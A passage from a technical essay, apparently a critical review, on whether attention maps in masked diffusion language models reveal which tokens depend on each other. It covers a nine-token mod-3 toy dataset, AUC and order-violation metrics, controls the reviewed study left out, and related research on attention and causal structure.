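Once X2 = 0 is visible, Y1 must equal X1 and Y2 must equal X3, which creates two new dependencies. Revealing X4 = 1 adds three more. Y4 must now equal X5 + 1, and Y3 must equal X3 + 1. Since Y2 equals X3, Y3 must also equal Y2 + 1. Y2 and Y3 share no constraint and have no edge in the triangles, but they depend on each other through X3, which is still masked. Revealing X3 = 1 fixes Y2 and Y3, so the three dependencies among X3, Y2 and Y3 disappear. From then on the three graphs coincide. At the end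 the four Y tokens are still masked, but each is determined, so a model that has learned the rules can fill them all in one step without error.

*Walk fast but be careful* (Bansal, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trained masked diffusion models on random walks over a fixed graph with 500 vertices, without showing them the graph. Each token is the vertex visited at that step. The next vertex depends only on the current one, so the constraint graph is a chain. But distant positions can be dependent while everything between them is masked, so the context-dependence graph of a fully masked sequence can have many more edges than the chain. Revealing the middle position makes the two halves independent. The paper's sampler therefore reveals the midpoint first, then the midpoints of both halves together, and so on. With perfect predictions, it reproduces the distribution of walks exactly, in a number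 of steps that grows logarithmically with the length of the walk.

In large language models, visible context also seems to remove more dependence than it creates. Asadov and colleagues' four-token estimates for the base version of LLaDA averaged 5.5 bits of total correlation when the block and all the text after it were masked, and 1.8 bits when only the block was masked.

A researcher who wants to know which tokens a sampler can safely fill in together therefore needs a different true graph at every step. The triangles, restricted to the masked tokens, are easier to use, but they can connect a pair that is currently independent, such as X1 and X2 in a blank sequence, and omit a current dependence, such as the one between Y2 and Y3.

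### Four tokens without an edge that still depend on each other

Even the correct pairwise graph at each step isn't enough to tell a sampler which tokens it can fill together. Suppose X1 and X5 are visible and the other seven tokens are masked. Take the Y tokens with alternating signs and write out what each one stands for:

Y1 − Y2 + Y3 − Y4 = (X1 + X2) − (X2 + X3) + (X3 + X4) − (X4 + X5) = X1 − X5 (mod 3)

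The three masked X tokens cancel, so the alternating sum of the four Y tokens must equal X1 − X5 mod 3, which is already known. In the sample sequence, the alternating sum is 2 − 1 + 2 − 0 = 3, which is 0 mod 3, and X1 − X5 = 2 − 2 = 0.

No two of the Y tokens share a constraint, so the triangles have no edge between any of them. The pairwise Markov graph and the context-dependence graph have none either, because any three of the Y tokens are independent given X1 and X5. Each Y token is uniform on 0, 1 and 2. If a sampler fills all four independently, their alternating sum is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, so the result is consistent with X1 and X5 only one time in three. Otherwise, no choice of X2, X3 and X4 can satisfy all the constraints. The total correlation of the four tokens given X1 and X5 is 1.585 bits, all of it from a four-way interaction.

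Azangulov and colleagues start from the condition that a batch is safe only if its joint distribution equals the product of the separate predictions. Checking this directly is impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the batch. Their sampler, PUNT, approximates the check by provisionally revealing some candidates and testing whether the predictions for others change. With four candidates, Y1 to Y4 in that order, it needs two tests. It would first reveal Y1 and Y2 and check Y3 and Y4, then reveal Y1 and Y3 and check Y2 and Y4. No prediction would change in either test, since any three of the tokens are independent, so PUNT would accept all four and make the same error.

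*Counterfactual Probing for Parallel Unmasking with Hidden Forest Structure* (2026) avoids such cases because its guarantees assume that every sequence has positive probability and that the graph has no loops. Its sampler tests for an edge between two tokens by filling in all the others, changing one of the two and checking whether the prediction for the other changes. The nine-token dataset violates both assumptions. If we fill in everything except Y1 and then change X2, the resulting sequence usually breaks the constraint on Y2. Such a sequence can't occur, so the data don't determine what a model should predict for it.

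The triangles do show that the four Y tokens may not be independent. Y1 connects to Y2 through X2, Y2 to Y3 through X3, and Y3 to Y4 through X4, and those X tokens are all masked. Under the global form, masked tokens are guaranteed to be jointly independent only if no path of masked tokens connects them. Kim and colleagues state this condition but don't enforce it, because checking it takes a lot of computation and enforcing it would leave very small batches. In this example all seven masked tokens are connected, so enforcing the condition would let the sampler fill only one at a time.

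The strict condition can also be far too restrictive. In a blank sequence all nine tokens are connected, yet a sampler can fill X1 to X5 together without error and then fill all four Y tokens in a second step.

Kim and colleagues justify the looser rule by claiming that, in language, "instances of joint dependence arising solely from indirect paths are negligible". They give no citation or experiment for this. The nine-token experiment can't support the claim because it tests whether attention separates edges from non-edges, not whether tokens without an edge are safe to fill together.

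The counterexample also doesn't prove that their sampler fails. The sampler fills tokens with high degree first, so given the exact triangles it would start with X3. That rules out Y2 and Y3, which share constraints with X3, but allows Y1 and Y4. X3, Y1 and Y4 are independent given X1 and X5.

Their benchmark results are only indirect evidence. On a set of Latin square and Sudoku puzzles, where exact rules overlap much as they do in the nine-token dataset, the main version of their sampler scored 27.3, against 28.6 to 30.1 for three samplers that ignore dependencies between positions. It also used fewer steps, which may explain the small gap. Sudoku is also a weak test because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, common puzzles often have only one solution. Every empty cell is then already determined, and no dependence remains, direct or indirect.

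The measurements by Asadov and colleagues don't settle the question either, because they don't separate direct from indirect dependence. They also cover only neighbouring tokens, while the claim concerns batches of tokens that a sampler has selected because attention between them is low. Estimating the total correlation of those batches would test the claim more directly.

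## How well attention recovers the graph in the nine-token experiment

In the nine-token experiment, attention mostly separates tokens that share a constraint from tokens that don't. Kim and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.928 against the four triangles, where guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect signal gives 1. Pairs with an edge received 2.204 times as much attention as pairs without one. When they ranked the tokens by how much attention connects them to the others, only 4% of token pairs were in the reverse of their true order by degree. However, a score that uses only the distance between two positions can reach an AUC of 0.951, so the result is weaker evidence than it looks.

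### Thirty models at seven steps

Kim and colleagues trained 30 separate eight-layer masked diffusion models for 20,000 steps each. The models then filled blank sequences one token at a time in random order, and the researchers recorded the attention weights at each step. The sequence has nine masked tokens at step 1 and one fewer at each later step, down to three at step 7. The researchers stopped there because the two tokens left at step 8 form only one pair, with no other pair to compare it with. They averaged each measure over 100 random paths and over the 30 models. The headline numbers are unweighted means of the seven steps.

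Some steps provide much more evidence than others. At step 1 every path starts from the same blank sequence, so each model produces the same attention map on all 100 paths, and the average is over 30 different maps. At step 7 only three pairs remain. Of the 84 possible sets of three tokens, 20 contain no edge and 4 are complete triangles, so the AUC is undefined for those 24. For the other 60, the AUC is based on two comparisons, compared with 288 at step 1. Both steps still count equally towards the mean.

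### The edge score, the AUC and the ratio

Attention weights have a direction and the edges of the graph don't, so Kim and colleagues define the edge score of a pair as the average of the weights in both directions:

sᵢⱼ = (aᵢⱼ + aⱼᵢ) / 2

Here aᵢⱼ is averaged over all heads in the last two layers. If X1 puts 30% of its attention on Y1, and Y1 puts 10% on X1, their edge score is 0.2. Only pairs of tokens that are both still masked get a score, because a sampler only has to decide about those pairs.

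In a blank sequence, the AUC compares each of the 12 edges with each of the 24 non-edges, for a total of 288 comparisons. A comparison counts as one point if the edge has the higher score and half a point if the two are tied. If all attention weights are equal, every comparison is a tie and the AUC is 0.5. An AUC of 0.928 would mean about 267 points out of 288.

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If every edge scored 0.11 and every non-edge 0.10, the AUC would be 1, but a sampler that treats scores above 0.12 as edges would find none. The ratio of the mean edge score to the mean non-edge score measures the size of the gap, and equal attention gives a ratio of 1. But a few very high scores can dominate the ratio. For example, the perfect detector of pairwise Markov dependence described earlier has an infinite ratio despite its AUC of 0.58.

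There are twice as many non-edges as edges, so a ratio of 2.204 means that edges receive 2.204 / (2.204 + 2) ≈ 52% of the attention between different masked tokens, compared with 33% if all weights were equal. Almost half of this attention still goes to pairs that share no constraint.

### The degree proxy mostly reflects attention received

The sampler of Kim and colleagues fills tokens with many edges first, so it needs to rank the tokens by degree. Counting edges would require a threshold that separates them from non-edges, and they acknowledge that an exact one is hard to choose. Instead they add up a token's edge scores:

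d̃ᵢ = Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

The sum runs over all other masked tokens j. It gives an estimate of the degree without a threshold.

The weights from each position add up to 1, and this still holds after averaging over heads and layers. In a blank sequence, the attention that token i gives to other tokens is therefore 1 − aᵢᵢ, where aᵢᵢ is the weight it puts on itself. The proxy becomes

d̃ᵢ = ½ (1 − aᵢᵢ) + ½ (attention that i receives from the other tokens)

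The first part lies between 0 and ½ regardless of the token's degree and is the same for tokens with the same self-attention weight. The attention a token receives can range from 0 to 8, so it usually determines the order. Once some tokens are visible, the first part shrinks by i's attention to them.

Suppose attention followed the triangles exactly, with each token dividing its attention equally among its neighbours and putting none on itself. X2, for instance, would receive ½ from X1, ¼ from X3, ½ from Y1 and ½ from Y2. The table shows the result for all nine tokens:

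| Tokens | True degree | Attention received | Degree proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X2, X4 | 4 | 1.75 | 1.375 |
| X3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| X1, X5, Y1, Y4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| Y2, Y3 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

The proxy ranks all tokens of degree 4 above all tokens of degree 2, but it is only about 1.5 times as large for twice the degree. It also differs between tokens of equal degree, because X3 has two neighbours that divide their attention four ways and X2 has only one.

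The proxy can also fail when attention picks out every edge. Suppose each token gives almost all its attention to its neighbours of degree 2, if it has any, and a tiny amount to the rest. X1 and Y1 then attend mainly to each other, and X2 receives little from either. Every edge still scores above every non-edge, so the AUC is 1. But of the 18 comparisons between a token of degree 4 and one of degree 2, the proxy gets 16 wrong. A high AUC doesn't guarantee a good ranking by degree, so Kim and colleagues were right to measure the two separately.

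### What an order violation rate of 0.04 means

The order violation rate (OVR) is the fraction of all pairs of masked tokens in which the token with the lower true degree has the higher proxy. A blank sequence has 36 pairs. Three tokens have degree 4 and six have degree 2, so only 3 · 6 = 18 pairs have a true order that the proxy could reverse. A proxy that reversed all of them would have an OVR of 18/36 = 0.5, and random guessing gives 0.25. An OVR of 0.04 is therefore far better than chance, though less impressive than it would be if guessing gave 0.5.

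Both reference values change as the sampler reveals tokens, because the remaining tokens lose neighbours. If it reveals X1, for example, X2 drops to degree 3 and Y1 to degree 1. X3 and X4 still have degree 4, and the other four tokens have degree 2. The two tokens differ in degree in 21 of the 28 remaining pairs, so the highest possible OVR is 0.75. If the sampler reveals Y2 instead, they differ in only 17 pairs, and the maximum is 0.61.

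The next table gives the averages for each step, calculated from the graph on the assumption that all orders of filling are equally likely:

| Step | Masked tokens | Edges | Non-edges | Highest possible OVR | OVR from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 12 | 24 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 8 | 9.3 | 18.7 | 0.72 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 10 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.3 | 6.7 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
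| 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| Mean | | | | 0.61 | 0.31 |

The same OVR can therefore mean different things at different steps. An OVR of 0.25 is no better than guessing at step 1, but at step 2 it means the proxy reverses only about a third of the pairs that differ in degree. Dividing the number of reversed pairs by the number of pairs that differ in degree fixes this. Guessing then gives 0.5 at every step, and the worst possible value is 1.

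Kim and colleagues don't report this version, but we can estimate it from the table. The average OVR is 0.04 and the average maximum is 0.61, so the proxy reversed about 7% of the pairs that differ in degree. Here, a token's degree counts only its edges to tokens that are still masked. If we use degrees from the full graph instead, the maximum averages 0.5 at every step and the estimate rises to 8%.

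The OVR also counts only strict reversals, so a proxy that gave every token the same value would get a perfect score of 0. Exact ties are unlikely with ordinary attention weights, but a model with equal attention would produce them in a blank sequence, and Huang and Mirzasoleiman showed that such a model can learn a parity rule. Counting ties as half a reversal, as the AUC does, would give this model the score expected from guessing.

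### The last layers do best

Kim and colleagues also compared seven choices of layers. The last column of this table is an estimate, which divides the OVR by the average maximum of 0.61:

| Layers | AUC | Ratio | OVR | Pairs reversed, of those that differ in degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last two | 0.93 | 2.20 | 0.04 | 7% |
| Last one | 0.92 | 2.16 | 0.06 | 10% |
| Last four | 0.90 | 2.06 | 0.08 | 13% |
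| All eight | 0.87 | 1.95 | 0.15 | 24% |
| First four | 0.81 | 1.81 | 0.22 | 36% |
| First two | 0.78 | 1.72 | 0.29 | 47% |
| First one | 0.73 | 1.62 | 0.37 | 60% |

The first layer separates edges from non-edges better than chance, with an AUC of 0.73, but ranks the tokens by degree worse than chance. This is possible because, as explained above, a layer can favour the right pairs while directing most of its attention to tokens with few edges. Averaging over all eight layers, which seems a natural default, reverses the order of more than three times as many pairs of tokens as using the last two.

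Kim and colleagues take their headline numbers from the best row, and they compared the rows on the same task that they use as evidence. They have a separate reason to prefer upper layers, since earlier research on language models found that lower layers mostly handle local information. The choice also matters little for the toy result, because the AUC would have been 0.92 instead of 0.93 if they had committed to the last layer in advance. They don't report the spread over the 30 models for this comparison, so it isn't clear whether a gap this small is real.

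The same layers may not be best elsewhere. Kim and colleagues cite the comparison to justify averaging over the last 30% of layers in large models. But in *Attention-Discounted Adaptive Sampler for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Sahin, Cevher and colleagues (2026) tried several options for a similar sampler and chose the final layer alone.

A rule that works on synthetic data may also fail on a large model. Asadov and colleagues tested rules for predicting total correlation from a model's separate predictions. On synthetic tasks, the gap between the two highest probabilities at a position predicted total correlation better than the highest probability alone, by 0.39 in rank correlation. This advantage disappeared on large models. When they judged each block by its weakest position, the highest probability was the better predictor in seven of eight settings.

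### What distance alone can achieve

Every sequence in the dataset has the same graph at the same positions. The five X tokens always occupy positions 1 to 5 and the four Y tokens positions 6 to 9. For example, X2 and Y1 are always at positions 2 and 6 and always share a constraint. A fixed list of 36 numbers, one for each pair of positions, could therefore get an AUC of 1 and an OVR of 0 regardless of the tokens' values.

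Even the distance between positions is nearly enough. Neighbouring X tokens are 1 apart, each Xi is 5 away from Yi, and each Xi+1 is 4 away from Yi. This table sorts all 36 pairs by distance:

| Distance | Edges | Non-edges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 0 | 6 |

The best ranking puts pairs at distance 5 first, then distance 4, then distance 1, then all others. An edge scores one point for each non-edge it ranks above and half a point for each tie. Each of the four edges at distance 5 ranks above all 24 non-edges and scores 24. Each of the four at distance 4 ranks above 23 non-edges and ties with one, X1–X5, so it scores 23.5. Each of the four at distance 1 ranks above 19 non-edges, ties with four and ranks below X1–X5, so it scores 21. The total is 4 · (24 + 23.5 + 21) = 274 points out of 288, an AUC of 0.951.

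That figure is for a blank sequence, while the 0.928 for attention is a mean over seven steps. But if we pool all comparisons at each step, the AUC of the same ranking rises gradually to 0.975 at step 7, with a mean of about 0.96. Distance alone could therefore account for all of the separation that Kim and colleagues found.

The result is still not trivial, because the ranking 5, 4, 1 comes from the true graph and simple guesses about distance do badly. A score that falls steadily with distance has an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than chance, because it ranks the edges at distances 4 and 5 below many non-edges. Predicting edges only between adjacent tokens reaches just 0.58. A general tendency to attend to nearby tokens would therefore score poorly. To score above 0.9, a model has to single out distances 4 and 5, and its only reason to do so is that tokens at those distances share a constraint.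 Since all pairs of tokens are independent, it must have learned this from the three-way rules.

### How the models encode position

The toy models can easily use the distance between positions. Kim and colleagues follow the design in *Your Absorbing Discrete Diffusion Secretly Models the Conditional Distributions of Clean Data* (2024), which uses rotary encoding to rotate each query and key vector by an angle proportional to its position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on the hidden states at the two positions and on the distance and direction from one to the other. A head can therefore learn to attend to the position five places back, whatever token is there.

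At step 1 the sequence is blank. All nine positions hold the same mask token, so they start with the same hidden state. Each head then takes a weighted average of nine identical vectors. The weights add up to 1, so the average is the same at every position, whatever the weights are. The hidden states therefore remain identical through all eight layers. If rotary encoding is the models' only source of position information, the attention weights at this step depend only on the distance and direction between tokens and on how close a token is to either end of the sequence. Closeness to the ends matters because the weights from each position must add up to 1 over the positions that exist.

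This doesn't hurt the models' predictions, because every token in a blank sequence is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2. But it means that any separation in attention at step 1 reflects a learned map of positions. From step 2 on, the visible tokens make the hidden states differ, so attention could in principle depend on their values. The task never requires the attended positions to change with those values, since Y1 always depends on X1 and X2.

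The degree ranking gives some evidence that attention contains information beyond distance. Reversing a sequence leaves all distances unchanged, so a proxy built only from distances must give the same value to positions 2 and 8, to 3 and 7, and to 4 and 6. Positions 2, 3 and 4 hold the tokens of degree 4, while positions 6, 7 and 8 hold Y1, Y2 and Y3, which have degree 2. Such a proxy can do no better than chance on the nine comparisons between these two groups, so its OVR in a blank sequence is at least 0.125 if ties count as half.

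Attention's OVR of 0.04 is well below that, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable. The 0.04 is a mean over seven steps, and by step 7 the distance ranking has an OVR of only about 0.01. Direction and closeness to the ends of the sequence could also break the tie between mirrored positions. So a low OVR is evidence against a ranking based on distance alone, but it doesn't rule out a fixed map of positions.

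The difference between a fixed attention map and one that follows the content is crucial for a sampler. In English, a verb agrees with a subject that may be one word or ten words earlier, and only the sentence itself shows which. The nine-token experiment can't test whether a map that recovers the right positions would adapt in this way, because the graph is the same in every sequence.

### Three missing controls

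Kim and colleagues don't report scores for an untrained model, for distance alone or for shuffled positions. Similar controls were already in use when researchers first compared attention with grammar. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, studied the 144 attention heads of BERT, an early masked language model. They took the word that received the most attention from a head as its guess for a grammatical link. For each type of link, they compared the best head with a rule that always picks the word at one fixed distance:

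| Link | Best head | Best fixed distance |
|---|---|---|
| Verb and its direct object | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Noun and its determiner, such as "the" | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Noun and a noun that modifies it | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| All links together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head for direct objects clearly does more than measure distance. The head for modifying nouns, at 70.4%, would look just as convincing if the last column didn't show that the fixed rule does equally well. *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and Bordia, 2019) similarly concludes that some heads track particular types of link, but no head recovers the structure of whole sentences significantly better than a trivial baseline.

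The easiest control would be to run the same measurements on 30 untrained networks with random weights. If their AUC is near 0.5, training produced the separation. The poor result for simple distance rules already makes this likely, but that evidence is indirect. The control would also help determine how much of the first layer's 0.73 comes from training, which is unclear from the layer comparison. Clark and colleagues included a version of this control. They trained a probe to predict grammatical links from all of BERT's attention maps together, then trained the same probe on a copy of BERT in which everything except the word and position embeddings was random. Although they noted that such baselines had been surprisingly strong in other probing experiments, the trained attention maps did substantially better in theirs.

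**Distance alone.** Reporting the 0.951 next to the 0.928 would show readers how little the AUC can measure beyond distance. Comparing only pairs that are equally far apart would be more informative. In a blank sequence, four edges and four non-edges have distance 1, which gives 16 comparisons. Each of the four edges at distance 4 can also be compared with the non-edge X1–X5, which gives four more. A score based only on distance gets exactly 0.5 on these 20 comparisons, so if attention did much better, it would have to contain other information. Kim and colleagues could check this on the models they already have. At step 1, a good result could still come from direction and from the ends of the sequence, so the later steps would be more informative.

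**Shuffled positions.** This control would require training new models. In the simplest version, each model gets one random arrangement of the nine tokens, which stays fixed throughout training. Any ranking of distances chosen in advance would then have an average AUC of 0.5 over many arrangements. If attention still scored around 0.9, the result would not depend on the original layout, in which all 12 edges fall at just three distances. But each model could still learn a fixed map of its own arrangement.

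A stricter version draws a new arrangement for every sequence, so no fixed attention map can recover the graph. *Sample, estimate, aggregate* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2024) does something comparable in causal discovery, the task of inferring from data which variables influence which. Its model learns from many synthetic datasets with different graphs and with variables assigned to positions at random, so it can't succeed by remembering that position 2 usually connects to position 6. In the nine-token dataset, a masked token doesn't show whether it is X2 or Y3, so each position would also need a visible label giving the token's role. The model would have to use these labels to find the tokens that share a constraint.

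## When attention matches the dependency graph and when it does not

Kim and colleagues justify reading attention as dependence with a short argument and the nine-token experiment. The argument has gaps, and tests on other synthetic data show that these gaps matter. Attention recovers a known graph almost perfectly in some models, but other models learn their data well and have attention maps that look nothing like the data's dependency structure.

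### From a low weight to independence

Kim and colleagues reason in three steps:

1. If position i puts almost no weight on position j, the model makes little use of the hidden state at j when it predicts the token at i.
2. Given the other tokens, revealing the token at j would therefore hardly change the prediction at i.
3. So the two tokens are approximately independent given the others.

In symbols, p(Xi | all other tokens) ≈ p(Xi | all other tokens except Xj). If this approximation holds and the model's predictions are accurate, Xi and Xj are by definition conditionally independent given the other tokens. It is harder to justify inferring the approximation from a low attention weight.

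Information from one token can reach another position without direct attention between them. Suppose a mod-3 triple has a and b visible and y masked. In layer 1, position b attends to a, and the feed-forward network at position b computes and stores (a + b) mod 3. In layer 2, position y attends only to b and copies the result. The attention weight from y to a is zero in both layers, but the prediction for y changes whenever a changes. Position y could also collect both tokens in an early layer and attend to anything afterwards. Kim and colleagues read the last two of eight layers in their toy models, so information can move between positions in the six layers before those they measure.

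One common fix is to multiply the attention maps of successive layers to include the indirect path from y through b to a. In *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2026) still class this as a heuristic because it tracks the attention weights rather than their effect on the output.

The weight also doesn't reflect the size of what a head passes on. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector computed from the hidden state at j, so a weight of 0.05 on a vector of length 20 contributes as much as a weight of 1 on a vector of length 1. Averaging over heads can also hide one head's strong attention to j. In a layer with 32 heads, like those of iLLaDA, if one head put all its attention on j and the other 31 put none there, the average weight would be about 3%, the same as each token gets when attention is spread equally over 32 tokens.

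Attention can also miss a dependency because of when it is measured. The argument is about what would happen if the token at j became visible, but Kim and colleagues read the weight while both positions are still masked. At that point the hidden state at j contains nothing about its token beyond what the visible text already implies, so attending to it helps the model little. Suppose the second of two tokens always copies the first, so that either one determines the other, and a model has learned to attend only to visible tokens. While both are masked, the weights between them are near zero, so the sampler would fill them together and often get two different tokens.

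The nine-token models seem to avoid this problem, probably because their heads can select positions by distance, whether or not the tokens there are masked. *OrderGPT* (2026), another recent system that turns attention into a dependency graph, avoids it by averaging the weight from i to j only over predictions for which j is already visible. It then takes the geometric mean of the two directions, so weights of 0.4 and 0 give a score of 0. Kim and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, which gives 0.2. However, the *OrderGPT* graph is an average over many contexts, and a sampler needs the dependencies in the current one.

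High attention without dependence is less harmful to a sampler than a missed dependency, since a false edge only makes the sampler fill fewer tokens at once. But it still misleads anyone who reads the attention map as a dependency graph. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) summarises 2019 experiments by Serrano and Smith in which removing tokens with high attention often had little effect. Removing tokens with low attention sometimes ruined the prediction, so in those cases the attention map had missed a dependency.

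Attention can still be useful evidence of influence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a method that predicts from attention weights how much a language model's output will change if part of the input is removed. It does about as well as a method that carries out the removals for each example, and it needs much less computation. Its stated limitation is that it ignores interactions between input tokens, and in an XOR-like triple, y depends on a and b only through their interaction. With a and b visible, y is certain. Removing a, b, or both raises the uncertainty about y to 1.585 bits, although adding up the separate effects would predict 3.17 bits for removing both.

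### Pairwise couplings: a better model with a worse map

The gaps in the argument show what could go wrong. To find out what trained models do, Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023), in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model*, used data with known pairwise couplings. They generated 3,000 sequences of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 20 symbols. A table J determines which positions interact, with entries of 0 or 1, and a second table U determines how well any two symbols go together. If all other tokens are visible, the probability of symbol α at position i is proportional to

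exp(β · Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · U(α, sⱼ))

where sⱼ is the symbol at position j and β sets the strength of the couplings. They trained three kinds of transformer to fill in a masked token and compared the attention maps with J:

| Model | Prediction | Attention map |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary attention layer | Worse than the best possible | Shows J imperfectly |
| Three ordinary layers | Better than one layer | Harder to read |
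| One layer with attention based on position only | Reaches the best possible | Recovers J |

The position-only layer succeeds because its output has the same form as the formula. It calculates Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · V(α, sⱼ), where A is the attention map and V a learned table of symbols, so training can fit A to J and V to U. In an ordinary layer, the attention weights also depend on the symbols and the values also depend on the positions, so the layer can mix information about the two. Predictions improved as Rende and colleagues gradually reduced this mixing, and were best with none.

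With three layers, no single map corresponds to J, so Rende and colleagues averaged the last two layers, which had also worked best for Kim and colleagues on the nine-token data. Rende's group measured the squared difference between each model's map and J, but they used only this average for the three-layer model, so another combination might do better.

This data also suits attention unusually well because all the couplings, like attention weights, are positive or zero. If some pairs of positions attracted the same symbols that other pairs repelled, a single head with one table V could not represent both.

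### Why training finds the parents in a causal tree

Rende and colleagues show that attention can represent the couplings. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, explain how training finds the right positions. In their data, each token depends on at most one earlier token, its parent, so the graph is a tree or several separate trees. The graph is the same in every sequence, but each sequence has its own random table of probabilities for a token given its parent. Each sequence ends in a random token, and the model has to predict the next token as if that random token were its parent.

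Two attention layers can solve this. In the first, each position attends to its parent and copies the parent's token. In the second, the last position attends to earlier tokens whose parent had the same value as the last token, and averages them. Nichani and colleagues trained such models on several graphs, and the part of the first layer that links positions to each other converged to the adjacency matrix, the table with a 1 for each edge and a 0 elsewhere. They also proved, for a simplified version of the model, that after training each token with a parent puts nearly all its attention on that parent.

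The proof follows the gradient, which determines how much each training step changes each weight. Training starts from equal attention. For a token and its parent, the push towards a higher weight is then proportional to the χ² mutual information,

Σ p(x, y)² / (p(x) · p(y)) − 1

with the sum over all pairs of values. Like ordinary mutual information, it is zero exactly when the two tokens are independent. Other earlier tokens can share information with the child only through the tree, which loses some of it on the way, so they get a weaker push. The parent's weight grows fastest until it dominates.

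Training barely changes the attention of tokens without a parent, so it stays equal over all positions up to and including their own. A parentless token at position 2 therefore keeps half its attention on position 1, which an edge detector with one threshold for the whole map could mistake for a dependency.

The theorem covers only trees, so extending it to an XOR-like triple is an inference. In a mod-3 triple, each of the nine combinations of a and y has probability 1/9, so the χ² mutual information is 9 · (1/9)² / (1/3 · 1/3) − 1 = 0. For a copied token with three values, it is 2. The pairwise signal that leads training to the parent in a tree is zero for both inputs of a triple, just as it is for unrelated tokens. Training has to find the inputs from a signal that involves all three tokens at once. If attention happens to put more weight on a, b becomes informative, because b determines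 y once a is known. This would fit a delay followed by rapid learning, which Barak and colleagues saw for parity. The models of Kim and colleagues evidently found the triples, but the theorem doesn't explain how.

Nichani and colleagues also tried tokens with two or three parents. They constructed a model with one first-layer head for each parent, and in their experiments trained models converged to it. They did not explain how training reaches this solution, because the heads all start out alike and have to end up attending to different parents. These experiments don't test the XOR case either, because the probability tables are random, and a random table almost always leaves some dependence between a child and each single parent.

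Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Directed Acyclic Graphs via Kernel-Guided Mutual Information*, proved that a one-layer model's attention can converge to the true graph when a child has several parents, if the usual training objective is replaced with one that ties each head to a different parent. To tell the parents apart, they assume that the child's distribution given one parent alone differs from its distribution given another parent alone. A mod-3 triple breaks this assumption, because both distributions are uniform. It also breaks the proof's requirement that every outcome have positive probability. Adding noise to y would fix the second problem but not the first, since both distributions would remain uniform.

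### Solving the task with equal attention

In the tree task, the model has to single out one position, and it does so through attention. Other tasks can be solved without attention singling out any position. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studies Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types. For example, "[ ]" is valid and "[ ( ] )" is not. To choose a closing bracket, a model needs the type of the last bracket that is still open. A programmer would keep the open brackets on a stack, and in the matching attention pattern each position attends to the last open bracket.

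A two-layer model's attention patterns allow perfect prediction at any length only if the contributions of an opening bracket and its partner cancel in the second layer. The idea of the proof is to insert the same matched pair, such as "( )", into a sequence many times, which doesn't change the correct continuation. The second layer adds up contributions from all tokens and rescales the total to a fixed size, so if each pair added something to the total, enough pairs would drown out the information about the bracket that is still open. Under some technical assumptions, this cancellation is also enough for a perfect model to exist.

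Many attention patterns meet this condition, including equal attention to every token. For example, the first layer can work out how deeply each bracket is nested by comparing the number of opening and closing brackets so far. In the second layer, each opening bracket can contribute a vector for its type and depth, and its partner can contribute the same vector with a minus sign, so matched pairs cancel. After "[()", only the vector for "[" remains, so the next closing bracket must be "]". If several brackets are still open, the deepest one closes first. The feed-forward network can identify that bracket from the combined vectors, even though the attention map is completely flat. Wen and colleagues trained models with attention fixed in this way, and the models reached more than 99% accuracy.

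They also used ordinary training on two-layer models, with one head per layer, using sequences of fewer than 28 brackets with two bracket types and at most four levels of nesting. All the models predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns didn't resemble a stack. The patterns also varied with the random initialization. Across 40 initializations, the average squared difference between the attention maps for one test sequence was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for random maps. A more restricted first layer reduced this difference to 0.24, so the variation depends heavily on how restricted the architecture is.

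This is strong evidence against expecting every successful model to produce one particular attention map. It is weaker evidence about dependency graphs, because the stack pattern represents only one algorithm for the task, and a model that attends to other brackets may still be using real dependencies. Most of the models also did much worse on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so they hadn't learned the exact rule.

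Modular addition, the rule in the nine-token dataset, doesn't require selective attention either. Parity is addition mod 2, and Huang and Mirzasoleiman's model learned it with all attention weights equal. Equal weights can also work for mod 3. A model could represent 0, 1 and 2 as arrows of equal length at 0°, 120° and 240°. Attention would then output the average of the arrows for a and b, and the feed-forward network would double the average's angle. For a = 0 and b = 1, the average points to 60°, which doubles to 120°, the arrow for 1. For a = 1 and b = 2, it points to 180°, which doubles to 360°, the arrow for 0. The other combinations also work.

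In a longer sequence, the model must also identify which two tokens to add. If each hidden state includes its position, the value vectors can keep tokens from different positions distinct, and the feed-forward network can pick the right ones out of the average. The toy models of Kim and colleagues use rotary encoding, which affects only the attention weights. If that is their only source of position information, a model with equal weights in every layer would make the same prediction at every masked position, so it couldn't fill in Y1 and Y2 correctly when they differ. These models therefore need unequal attention in at least one layer, which makes the nine-token test more favorable to attention than the rule alone would suggest.

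### Attention against gradients and interventions

A gradient measures how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. It accounts for the size of the value vectors and for every path through the network, including indirect ones, so it avoids several of the objections to attention. Wang and colleagues compared gradients with attention in transformers trained to predict the next values of simulated time series. The series had 10 to 50 variables, each of which depended on past values of about three others.

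For each past value xⱼ and each target y, they define a sensitivity

Hⱼ = average of (∂ log p(y | past) / ∂xⱼ)²

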